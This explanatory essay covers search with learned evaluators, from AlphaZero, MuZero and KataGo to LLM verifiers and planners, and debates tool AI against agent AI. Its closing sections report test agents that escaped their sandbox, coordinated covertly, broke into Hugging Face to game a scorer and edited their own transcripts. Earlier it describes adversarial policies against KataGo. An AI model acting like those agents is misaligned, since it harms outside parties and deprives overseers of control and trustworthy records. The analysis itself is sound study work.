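Here **c** lists the position's score on each concept, **w** gives each concept a weight, and *b* is a constant. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1, so the same advantage matters less in a position that is already won. If one extra pawn had a weight of 0.3 (an invented number), it would raise the predicted value from 0 to 0.29 in an equal position, but only from 0.991 to 0.995 in a position already worth nine extra pawns.

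When McGrath and colleagues predicted the evaluator's output using only the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the fitted weights approached the values chess players commonly give the pieces. They then used six broader Stockfish terms. Material began to predict the output after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility did so from about 32,000.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between successive versions before he saw these results. He thought the version trained for 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, while the one trained for 32,000 steps evaluated it well. He saw the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps in king safety. His account matches the weights, which suggests that the weights capture something about how AlphaZero plays.

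A concept that predicts the evaluator's output need not cause it. If positions with mobile pieces usually share some other feature, the network might respond to that feature instead. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only correlation. Changing one chess concept without changing others is also hard. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attacking rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

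*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) looks for Hex concepts in an AlphaZero network trained on the game. One is the *bridge*, a pattern of two stones that the opponent can't separate with one move. The paper argues that strong play alone doesn't reveal whether a system is "right for the right reasons" or how it will behave in new situations. According to McGrath and colleagues, the work examined both whether the network represents the concepts and whether it uses them.

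Another weakness of using the chess probes to check an objective is that their training and test positions both came from a database of human games. An evaluator that goes wrong in strange positions could still look normal in these tests, which is the kind of situation the 2019 warning was about.

The meaning of a score also depends on the search around the evaluator. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's estimate of the Stockfish score was furthest from the true score. In all 12 of these positions where the estimate favoured White more than the true score did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluator doesn't need to account for such a threat because the search plays out captures first. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

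AlphaZero's leaf scores are harder to interpret because they may already include some look-ahead. A probe could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead.

### Concepts that people had no name for

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers think to test. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead describes a way to extract new concepts from AlphaZero's activations. The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, then looked for concepts that could explain its plans in those positions. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI system and a mathematical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games suggested it was new.

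The new concepts had no names, so the researchers explained them with puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied example positions alongside parts of AlphaZero's search tree, and improved at solving positions that used the concepts. People can therefore learn some of what the evaluator and policy network respond to, even when chess theory has no word for it. The tree helped by showing where a plan led, and the activations identified what the examples had in common.

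This is still far from reading the whole evaluator. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a simple direction in the activations, and it uses one concept at a time to explain a plan. Better results on the puzzles also don't show that the grandmasters weighed a concept as AlphaZero does. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* notes that AlphaZero and human players have different objectives, since AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions assuming both sides play perfectly. A person may choose a slightly worse position because the opponent will find it difficult.

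### When the positions in the tree are learned too

A reader of AlphaZero's search tree can at least set up each leaf on a board. MuZero searches with a learned world model, and each node contains a list of numbers instead of a position. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained this model to predict only the reward, the value of the state and the move probabilities that a search would produce. Nothing in the training requires the numbers to describe the board. They write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

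| In the search tree | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| State at each node | A position on the board | A list of numbers with no fixed meaning |
| Legal moves | The rules determine them at every node | The rules determine them only for the present position |
| Finished games | The code stops and uses the true result | The search can continue past the end, using the network's predictions |
| Visits and averages | Recorded | Recorded |

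In the ten-visit example, none of MuZero's average would therefore come from the rules. The network might correctly score the two wins as 1, but nothing in the tree would distinguish those scores from the network's other predictions.

For a board game, a reader could replay the moves along a branch to find the real position, because the moves still have their ordinary meaning. That wouldn't show whether MuZero's numbers represent the same position. In a task whose rules nobody can write down, the reader couldn't do even this partial check.

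MuZero's world model can leave out many details without being penalized in training. For example, if two positions differ only in where an unimportant pawn stands, and have the same value and best moves, the model can represent them with identical numbers. Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if it gives the same values as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer models are value-equivalent as the set grows, and that in the limit only the true model is. Since training covers a limited set, many incorrect models can do equally well.

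Such a model can still support excellent play. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as in training, it still matched a search that used the real rules. In Atari games, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations. They think this may be because the model was less accurate there.

Researchers have had some success in making these hidden states readable. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plots the states of a very small model and reports that training had strongly warped the original space, apparently according to the states' values. This makes sense for a model that learns only from rewards and values, but it means that two situations may have similar hidden states for reasons unrelated to their physical layout.

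*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reconstructs what MuZero's internal states represent in two board games and three Atari games. The predictions became less accurate as the search looked further ahead, though MuZero's planning corrected many of the errors. The states were easier to interpret in the board games than in Atari. To make the reconstruction possible, the researchers added training terms to make the states match real observations more closely, so the standard version of MuZero may be harder to interpret.

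The world model's errors also depend on which moves the search considers. Jinke He (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that the model was poor at evaluating policies it hadn't been trained on. The policy network partly hides this problem by directing the search towards moves the model predicts more accurately. If programmers replaced the evaluator with their own objective, the search might favour quite different moves, and the old world model could predict their consequences wrongly.

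A commenter in the 2019 discussion made the related objection that people who know exactly which objective a search uses may still be unable to predict what the system will do in a new environment, because its world model may make no sense there. A coauthor of "Risks from Learned Optimization" agreed, but replied that knowing the system's internal structure at least helps people work out where it will fail. For MuZero, this means checking the world model as well as the evaluator.

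### Does AlphaZero as a whole optimize its reward?

People who study alignment have also argued about whether AlphaZero's target is its reward, the result of the game. One participant in a forum exchange said it isn't, because training uses past results to produce an evaluator, and the search then looks for positions that the evaluator scores highly. The system might therefore pursue something that merely accompanied winning in training, such as capturing pieces. The participant would have accepted reward as the target if most of the optimization came from a search over true results.

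An opponent answered that the search corrects these errors. If the search runs long enough, the tree contains every possible continuation, and the rules determine the score of every leaf. On this view, the network is only a *cache*, a store of earlier results that saves the search from repeating work, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what it computes.

The mathematical part of this reply is correct. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this type of search converges on the value of perfect play in two-player zero-sum games. But it does so only as the number of simulations grows without bound, and 800 simulations in the middle of a chess game are far too few to approach that limit. Until the search reaches finished games, an error in the cache changes the answer. The two sides are in effect describing opposite ends of the ten-visit table.

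Training supports the reply more than a single search does. Near the end of a game, the search finds true results, and the network learns from them. Searches that start a few moves earlier can then use more accurate values, so over many games the information spreads back towards the opening. This should make the evaluator reliable in the kinds of position that AlphaZero often reaches in self-play. It helps much less in positions that rarely arise in self-play, and the weights stop being corrected when training ends.

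The opponent also pointed out that these programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, to make the win safer, and take large risks when they are behind. A program that maximized captures or its winning margin wouldn't do this. But the evaluator also learned from wins and losses, not margins, so it could produce the same behaviour without a deep search. The behaviour is good evidence against those two substitutes for winning, but not against subtler ones.

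The argument from unlimited search fails completely for MuZero. Its network scores even finished games, so searching forever would find the best play according to the learned model, even where the model is wrong. Only more training on real games could correct its mistakes. AlphaZero's search can correct some of its evaluator's mistakes during play, but before it reaches a true result, it may also steer towards positions that the evaluator overrates.

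## What does stronger search do with the errors of a learned evaluator?

A search that picks the highest-scoring option favours both good options and options that the evaluator overrates. Comparing more options makes the search more likely to find either kind. Whether more search helps therefore depends mainly on what kind of errors the evaluator makes and whether the search can reach outcomes that a rule scores exactly.

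### Picking the highest score

Suppose that all options are equally good, and that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator overrates the highest-scoring option by about 1.5 on average if the search compares 10 options, by 2.5 with 100 and by 3.2 with 1,000. This overrating comes entirely from selecting the highest score, since the average error over all the options is zero.

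Overrating the winner does no harm when all options are equally good. If their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of the winner's score is real and half is error. A larger search then finds a better option but also overrates it more.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a second evaluator is exact, except that it overrates one option in 1,000 by 10 points:

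| Options compared | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, rare large errors | Chance that a large error is among the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 63% |

The second evaluator is right 99.9% of the time, so a test on a few hundred random options would probably find no errors. Yet using it to search through 1,000 options leads to a worse choice than using it to search through 10.

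### What averaging can and can't remove

MCTS compares averages instead of single scores, and independent errors largely cancel in an average. If any two positions below a move have errors with correlation ρ, the error of an average over *n* positions has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Take ten equally good moves, with errors that are independent from one move to another. The evaluator then overrates the winning move by these amounts:

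| Positions averaged below each move | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.09 |

Averaging does not remove an error shared by the positions below a move. These positions have most of their pieces in common, so an evaluator that misjudges one will often misjudge the others in the same way. An error shared by all ten moves would not affect which move is chosen, because it would raise every score equally.

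MCTS also gives overrated lines more weight in the average, because it returns more often to lines that have scored well. But the extra visits reach later positions in those lines, which the evaluator may score more accurately.

### When looking deeper makes the choice worse

Traditional game programs use *minimax*, which scores a position using only the value of the best line of play from it. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that searching deeper with minimax can worsen play in a game invented by Judea Pearl. Programmers had long assumed that deeper search would improve play.

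The game starts with a board whose squares each contain a random 1 or −1. Two players take turns cutting the board into *b* strips and keeping only one, with the first player cutting vertically and the second horizontally. The value of the last remaining square determines the winner. The obvious evaluator counts the squares that favour the player.

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared this with a second game in which each move adds 1 to a position's strength or subtracts 1 from it, so that positions with the same parent have similar strengths. These are the shares of correct choices between a winning and a losing move, with five options per turn and seven moves left:

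| Search depth | Pearl's game | Game with similar siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, deeper search makes the choice of move closer to random until the search gets within one move of the end, where the evaluator makes no mistakes. With only two options per turn, deeper search helped instead, and the share of correct choices rose from 76.2% at depth 1 to 81.1% at depth 5.

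Nau also proved, more generally, that if positions have enough options, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that every move receives the highest value the evaluator can give, so the program has to choose at random. The proof assumes that the evaluator gives any position that top value with at least some minimum probability, regardless of its scores for most neighbouring positions, and that no game ends within the search.

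Chess breaks these assumptions in at least two ways. One move changes little on the board, so neighbouring positions tend to be similarly strong. Luštrek (2008) built that kind of dependence into a model in *Pathology in Heuristic Search*, and the pathology disappeared. Chess games can also end early. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran the same program with two evaluators. Deeper search made its choices worse only with the evaluator that did not recognize wins until the bottom of the tree.

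Searching deeper can sometimes lead to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024), *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found this effect in certain parts of chess.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also found that more search can make MCTS choose worse moves. They tested a version with no policy network on artificial games up to 50 moves deep. When every wrong move in a winning position lost the game, more search eventually made the choice worse in all their main settings. When a wrong move lost only half the time, this almost never happened.

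Theoretical work has proved that more search can lead to worse moves even with a perfect evaluator, if the search explores too evenly. Far below a winning move and a losing one in the search tree, the mix of won and lost positions becomes nearly the same, so the average evaluations no longer separate the two moves. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can also hide a real difference between moves. This work has not shown the effect in a real game.

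Neighbouring positions in chess and Go are similar, which protects both games from Nau's effect but also makes shared errors across those positions more likely. Go programs have a serious error of this kind.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary's tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

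The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped the trick, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against KataGo with this rule and got a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it.

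KataGo's developer then added positions from such games to its training, and the researchers trained the adversary further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again on a later KataGo and tried another, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. Each version in the table faced an adversary trained to beat it:

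| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No search | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Trained on ring positions, 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

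Increasing search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits per move to 10 million, raised the original KataGo's share of wins from 2.7% to 28%. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The results for 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each, so the opponent's true win rate at 10 million visits, measured at 72%, could plausibly be anywhere between about 58% and 84%.

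Search seems to have helped more after KataGo had trained on ring positions. Increasing the number of visits about 24-fold cut the adversary's win rate from 47% to 17.5%, although the 17.5% figure comes from only 40 games. We would expect this if training had made the error less uniform, because search could then more easily find a position that the evaluator judges correctly.

None of the defences held against new attacks. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, and ring attacks still beat it. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither exploits the other's mistake, so the mistake doesn't show up in the game results used for training.

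An adversary looked for these errors on purpose, which is a harsher test than ordinary play. But people can use the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### AlphaZero in games with known answers

A program trained by self-play can make frequent mistakes even when no opponent is looking for its weaknesses. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and checked their moves with exact solvers. In Chomp, a player picks a square on a rectangular board and removes it together with everything below and to the right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

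The standard method played no perfect game in 60 attempts at Connect Four, or in 60 on each of two Chomp boards.

| Game | Best moves, standard method | Best moves, with solver's answers in training | Perfect games, with solver's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 60 of 60 |

In sample games on square Chomp boards, the standard method made the best move on every winning turn. Square boards have a simple shortcut that other boards lack. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other side.

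The solver's answers changed only what the network learned from, not the search procedure, so the researchers think weak training signals explain much of the gap. One source of weak signals is that a player can win from a lost position if the opponent errs. In Connect Four, the player to move won from 14.4% of the positions that the solver rated as lost for that player, so training taught the network that those positions were good.

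Kong and colleagues didn't vary the amount of search, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes a longer search would have corrected. Their training runs were also short, with 10 rounds of 700 games for Chomp and 20 for Connect Four.

### How accurate must a verifier be?

When a language model searches for an answer, the evaluator is often a second model, called a verifier, that judges complete answers or single steps. In the simplest method, *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* complete answers and the verifier picks one. A tree search also uses the verifier to decide which unfinished answers to continue.

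Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, found that tree search needed a verifier with at least 90% accuracy to do clearly better than picking among complete answers. With language models as verifiers, the improvement might not justify the extra time.

Tree search probably needs the higher accuracy because it relies on the verifier more often. If a verifier keeps the right partial answer 90% of the time at each of five steps, the right answer survives all five only 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it survives 95% of the time. Keeping several partial answers at each step, as Tree of Thoughts does, makes losing the right one less likely but takes more computation.

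In best-of-*n*, an imperfect verifier limits what more sampling can achieve. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are correct and that a verifier judges any answer correctly 90% of the time. The verifier then accepts as many wrong answers as right ones, because wrong ones are nine times as common. If the system picks at random from the accepted answers, or from all of them when it accepts none, its accuracy is:

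| Answers sampled | Verifier that is 90% accurate | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 43% | 65% |
| 100 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 50% | Almost 100% |

The gains from the imperfect verifier shrink and then stop as the sample grows. They can reverse if the verifier gives graded scores and a few wrong answers score higher than any correct one. A larger sample is then more likely to contain such an answer, as in the example of rare large errors. Training on the verifier's scores makes these answers more common. DeepSeek had this problem when its model learned to exploit an evaluator of reasoning steps.

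### When does more search correct the evaluator?

More search reliably corrects an evaluator when the search reaches outcomes that exact rules can score. One example is *life-and-death* problems in Go, where the task is to determine whether a group of stones can escape capture. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes one in which Black has to let White capture some stones and then recapture. An AlphaZero-style network rated the wrong side as winning in some of the positions, probably because such patterns are rare in its training data. A solver that searches until it has a proof still found the answer after examining 46,557 positions.

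That is far fewer than the 10 million visits KataGo used per move when it lost to the ring attack. The solver could prove the answer to its narrow question, whereas KataGo's search had to rely on the network's scores for unfinished games. So the number of positions searched matters less than whether the search gets past the ones the evaluator scores wrongly.

In open-ended tasks, a search that compares more plans will keep finding higher scores, but there is rarely such a proof to show which of them are errors. The search can also favour plans whose consequences a learned world model predicts too optimistically.

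Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting the performance of MCTS against the amount of search before deploying it widely. For a learned evaluator, that plot has to use real outcomes, because the evaluator's own score for the chosen option will usually rise with more search, even when the choice is getting worse.

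## Who sets the goal when a learned model calls planners and tools?

A symbolic planner checks its plans against exact rules, so a longer search won't turn up plans that pass only because of evaluator errors. But the planner still has to be given a goal, and when requests arrive in ordinary language, a language model often writes it.

### From a request to a formal goal

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, connected GPT-4 to a symbolic planner of this kind. The planner reads problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which divides each problem into two files:

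- The *domain file* contains the rules of the world. It lists the possible actions, the conditions each action requires (its preconditions) and what each action changes (its effects).
- The *problem file* lists the objects, the starting state and the conditions that must hold at the end.

A human expert writes the domain file once. For each request, GPT-4 writes the problem file, the planner finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into English. GPT-4 also needs one example of a request with its problem file. Without one, the system solved none of the test tasks.

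Liu and colleagues tried 20 tasks in each of seven domains. These are the shares solved, counting any correct plan and not only the cheapest:

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers | 0% | 20% |
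| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |

*Large Language Models for Planning* (2025), a survey, similarly reports that language models translate into planning languages much better than they plan.

Most of the failures with the planner came from mistakes in the problem file. In the tile-painting tasks, for example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles are next to each other, so no plan could work. The planner returns nothing in that case, which makes the mistake easy to notice. Leaving a condition out of the goal makes the problem easier, so the planner still returns a plan and the mistake is harder to notice.

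Liu and colleagues also had a real robot tidy a home. The goal GPT-4 wrote had two conditions: the mustard bottle is in the pantry and the soup can is in the recycling bin. The goal didn't mention anything else in the home. GPT-4 also instructed the planner to minimize the total cost. The planner's plan had a cost of 22, compared with 31 for the plan GPT-4 made by itself.

### A valid plan that breaks a vase

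Suppose someone asks a robot to take a parcel from the front door to the study. A narrow hall connects the two, and a vase stands in the hall. The domain file gives the robot these actions, with invented costs:

- Picking up the parcel costs 1, and so does putting it down.
- Carrying the parcel through the hall costs 2 and breaks the vase if it is still there.
- Carrying the parcel round through the kitchen costs 5.
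- Moving the vase from the hall to a shelf by the front door costs 2.

The language model writes the goal as `(at parcel study)`, which is exactly what the person asked for. The planner returns the plan that goes through the hall because its total cost, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, is lower than that of any other plan. Each action's preconditions hold and the parcel arrives, but the vase breaks.

| Conditions in the goal | Cheapest plan | Cost | The vase at the end |
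|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel in the study | Go through the hall | 4 | Broken |
| Parcel in the study, vase unbroken | Move the vase, then go through the hall | 6 | On the shelf |
| Parcel in the study, vase unbroken and in the hall | Go round through the kitchen | 7 | Where it was |

The plan that breaks the vase is the most efficient way to meet the written goal, so a better planner would still choose it. People rarely mention conditions like keeping the vase intact because they take them for granted. A capable language model might add that condition without being asked, but then the learned model is deciding which unstated wishes to include in the goal.

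The domain file can also be wrong. If the expert forgot to record that the parcel can break the vase, adding "vase unbroken" to the goal won't change the plan, because under the planner's rules the vase survives the trip through the hall.

Reading the plan might not reveal the problem either, since its only steps are to pick up the parcel, carry it through the hall and put it down. The broken vase is listed as an effect in the domain file. Code could compare the states before and after the plan and list every change that wasn't part of the goal, which is easy in PDDL because it describes each state explicitly. The list would still omit any effect that the domain file leaves out.

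### Coded checks on a model's plans

In LLM+P, the planner does the searching. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, instead have the language model propose whole plans and use other programs to test them:

1. The model writes a candidate plan.
2. Several checkers, called critics, examine it. Hard critics test whether it is correct, for example whether every action's preconditions hold or whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can be language models themselves.
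3. A controller program combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
4. The system returns a plan once all the hard critics accept it.

For plans in PDDL, the hard critic can be the existing validator VAL. With its feedback, language models solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, and 70% of problems about transporting goods. They solved only about 10% of the block-stacking problems when the researchers disguised them by renaming objects and actions. Even then, any plan the system returned had passed VAL and was "guaranteed correct by its model".

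The title's claim that language models can't plan is based on tests of models from 2024 and earlier, before reasoning models learned to search in text. The checking scheme doesn't depend on that claim, because a model that plans better would need fewer rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary planner can be far more efficient on problems it can handle, but their scheme has the advantage of accepting requests that don't fit a planning language, such as a holiday with varied attractions.

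In the parcel example, a hard critic that uses the domain file and the written goal would catch some mistakes but not others:

| Mistake | Caught? |
|---|---|
| The robot puts the parcel down before picking it up | Yes, because a precondition fails |
| The plan leaves the parcel in the kitchen | Yes, because the goal isn't met |
| The written goal leaves out the vase | No, unless another critic has a rule against damage |
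| The domain file doesn't say that the vase can break | No |

A soft critic might flag breaking the vase, but if the critic is a language model, it is another learned evaluator that can make mistakes.

In Kambhampati and colleagues' design, an expert approves the rules for each domain and the user fills in what a request leaves out, both with help from a language model. In a travel-planning test, the researchers also had a language model list the kinds of critic the plans needed, under light human supervision, and found that models could write many of the critics. This saves work, but the model then helps decide what counts as a good plan as well as proposing plans.

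### The case for readable goals

People can read a goal file and a list of objections without examining a network's activations. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that readable goals and plans make AI systems much safer. The *language agents* they describe are programs that repeatedly call a language model and store goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The code around the model determines how it uses each kind of sentence.

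They think that stating a goal in words avoids the problem of choosing the wrong reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. Researchers could simply tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one.

They also expect language agents to distinguish means from ends. In another experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys for their own sake when keys were plentiful and chests were few. A language agent that knows what the keys are for would collect only as many as it needs. Finally, people or less capable AI systems could read a language agent's plans and stop it if it planned to seek power.

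Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the possible benefit using an earlier estimate that, if developers build AI with general human-level abilities, the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of it is about 10%. In their example, language agents would reduce this to about 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how much each step in the argument lowers the risk. They chose those reductions to show how the calculation works and didn't measure them.

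Holden Karnofsky argued for *tool AI* in discussions that began in 2011. A route planner such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, while an agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. If programmers keep calculation and action separate, a person can inspect a plan before anyone carries it out. In the parcel example, the user could notice the vase, change the goal and run the planner again.

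### The case that planners only add competence

The opposing view is that a planner helps a system reach whatever goal the controller gives it, and that making the planner safe and exact does not improve that goal. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern also gives reasons to doubt that a person will keep reviewing plans before the system acts on them.

As the AI improves, companies have a growing incentive to remove human review because it limits the system's speed. If a person's review takes up half the time needed for each decision, making the rest of the system infinitely fast would only double its overall speed. Gwern also expects systems that choose their own actions to learn better, since they can decide which data to collect and how long to work on a problem.

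Review is also unreliable. People check less as they come to trust a tool, and Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a plan's summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most. The three-step parcel plan leaves out such a drawback.

*Tools want to become agents* makes the related argument that if a tool is asked to find the best plan, that plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent, since the AI is one of its owner's resources. According to *LLMs as a planning overhang*, language models that only help people plan are not themselves the main danger, but would make later agents more capable.

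### How each side can answer the other

Much of Gwern's argument is a prediction about what people will build. That prediction can be correct even if systems that wait for approval are safer. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents. Someone who believes the prediction could therefore still want a law requiring human approval for some kinds of action.

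Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply more directly to the worry that the controller may have goals of its own. They imagine a future language model that, when asked to plan a party, writes a plan that secretly advances one of those goals. They think this is unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. A less capable model could check each plan as well.

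The first part of that reply doesn't fit many current agents. Developers tell models which tools they can use and train them on tasks that involve calling those tools, as in the mathematics experiments described earlier. Training rewards then influence what the model pursues alongside the written request, which brings back the problem that stating goals in words was meant to avoid.

The point about memory is stronger, but it holds only if the stored text describes what the agent will do and someone reads it in time. The reader also has to know how the code uses the text, since a program could do the opposite of every stored task.

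A user could give an agent a harmful goal, even if people can read the goal and the agent reliably follows it. Kirk-Giannini replies to this objection that the paper's central claim is about people losing control of AI, not misusing it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent must attack a target program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but intended the agents to work separately and without public internet access.

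The agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

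METR found that the agents' attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how an automated scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had given a different motive in July, writing that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it, and the attack grew out of this effort. METR understands that the scorer didn't check the transcripts for this.

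OpenAI's technical report says that agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions and other material relevant to their tasks. The agents may have had different reasons, but both accounts say they were trying to succeed in the evaluation.

People had set the tasks, and OpenAI's scorer determined what counted as a pass. But when a task was impossible, many agents pursued a passing score by other means. A passing score is like the parcel in the study because it leaves out most of what OpenAI wanted, including that the agents stay inside the test environment. The planner in the parcel example had no information that people cared about the vase, whereas METR found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned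 with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The agents also set goals for each other. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agent runs had received work that could be traced back to this agent.

OpenAI's test environment typically provided a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. The agents could use these tools to run programs and could exchange messages through the shared package service. By sharing results, the agents reached milestones that METR says they couldn't have reached alone. None of these tools is a planner or chooses a goal, so this part of the case supports the view that tools make agents better at pursuing goals that come from elsewhere.

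### What the records revealed, and when

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. These records let them reconstruct when agents found the board, how they divided the work and why they joined the attack. The discussion under the report's forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes an agent that recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

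Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were therefore right that an agent's plans can leave a readable trail, even when hundreds of agents are involved. But the trail didn't stop the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It had also missed a warning on 27 June, when staff investigating an alert found agents in an earlier ExploitGym run using the package service as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.

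The records were also less reliable than the log of AlphaZero's tree search, which the network cannot edit. In the intrusion, agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A small share of the agents' messages and activity was missing from the data. There was also so much material that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

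### What the intrusion doesn't show about inside search

METR's main evidence was text, so it doesn't show whether the models compared options within a forward pass. The agents could plan in their chains of thought and test ideas by running code. A group of agents can also search through many options by sharing their results, without any one network doing that search in its activations.

The agents' persistence in seeking a passing score doesn't show that they are mesa-optimizers either. A model with an internal objective of scoring well might behave this way, but so might one that had learned habits such as trying again after a failure and looking for weaknesses in the scorer. To tell these apart, researchers would need to find an objective in the activations and change it, much as they edited routes in the Sokoban network. The case also includes no comparison with copies of the models trained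 without tools.

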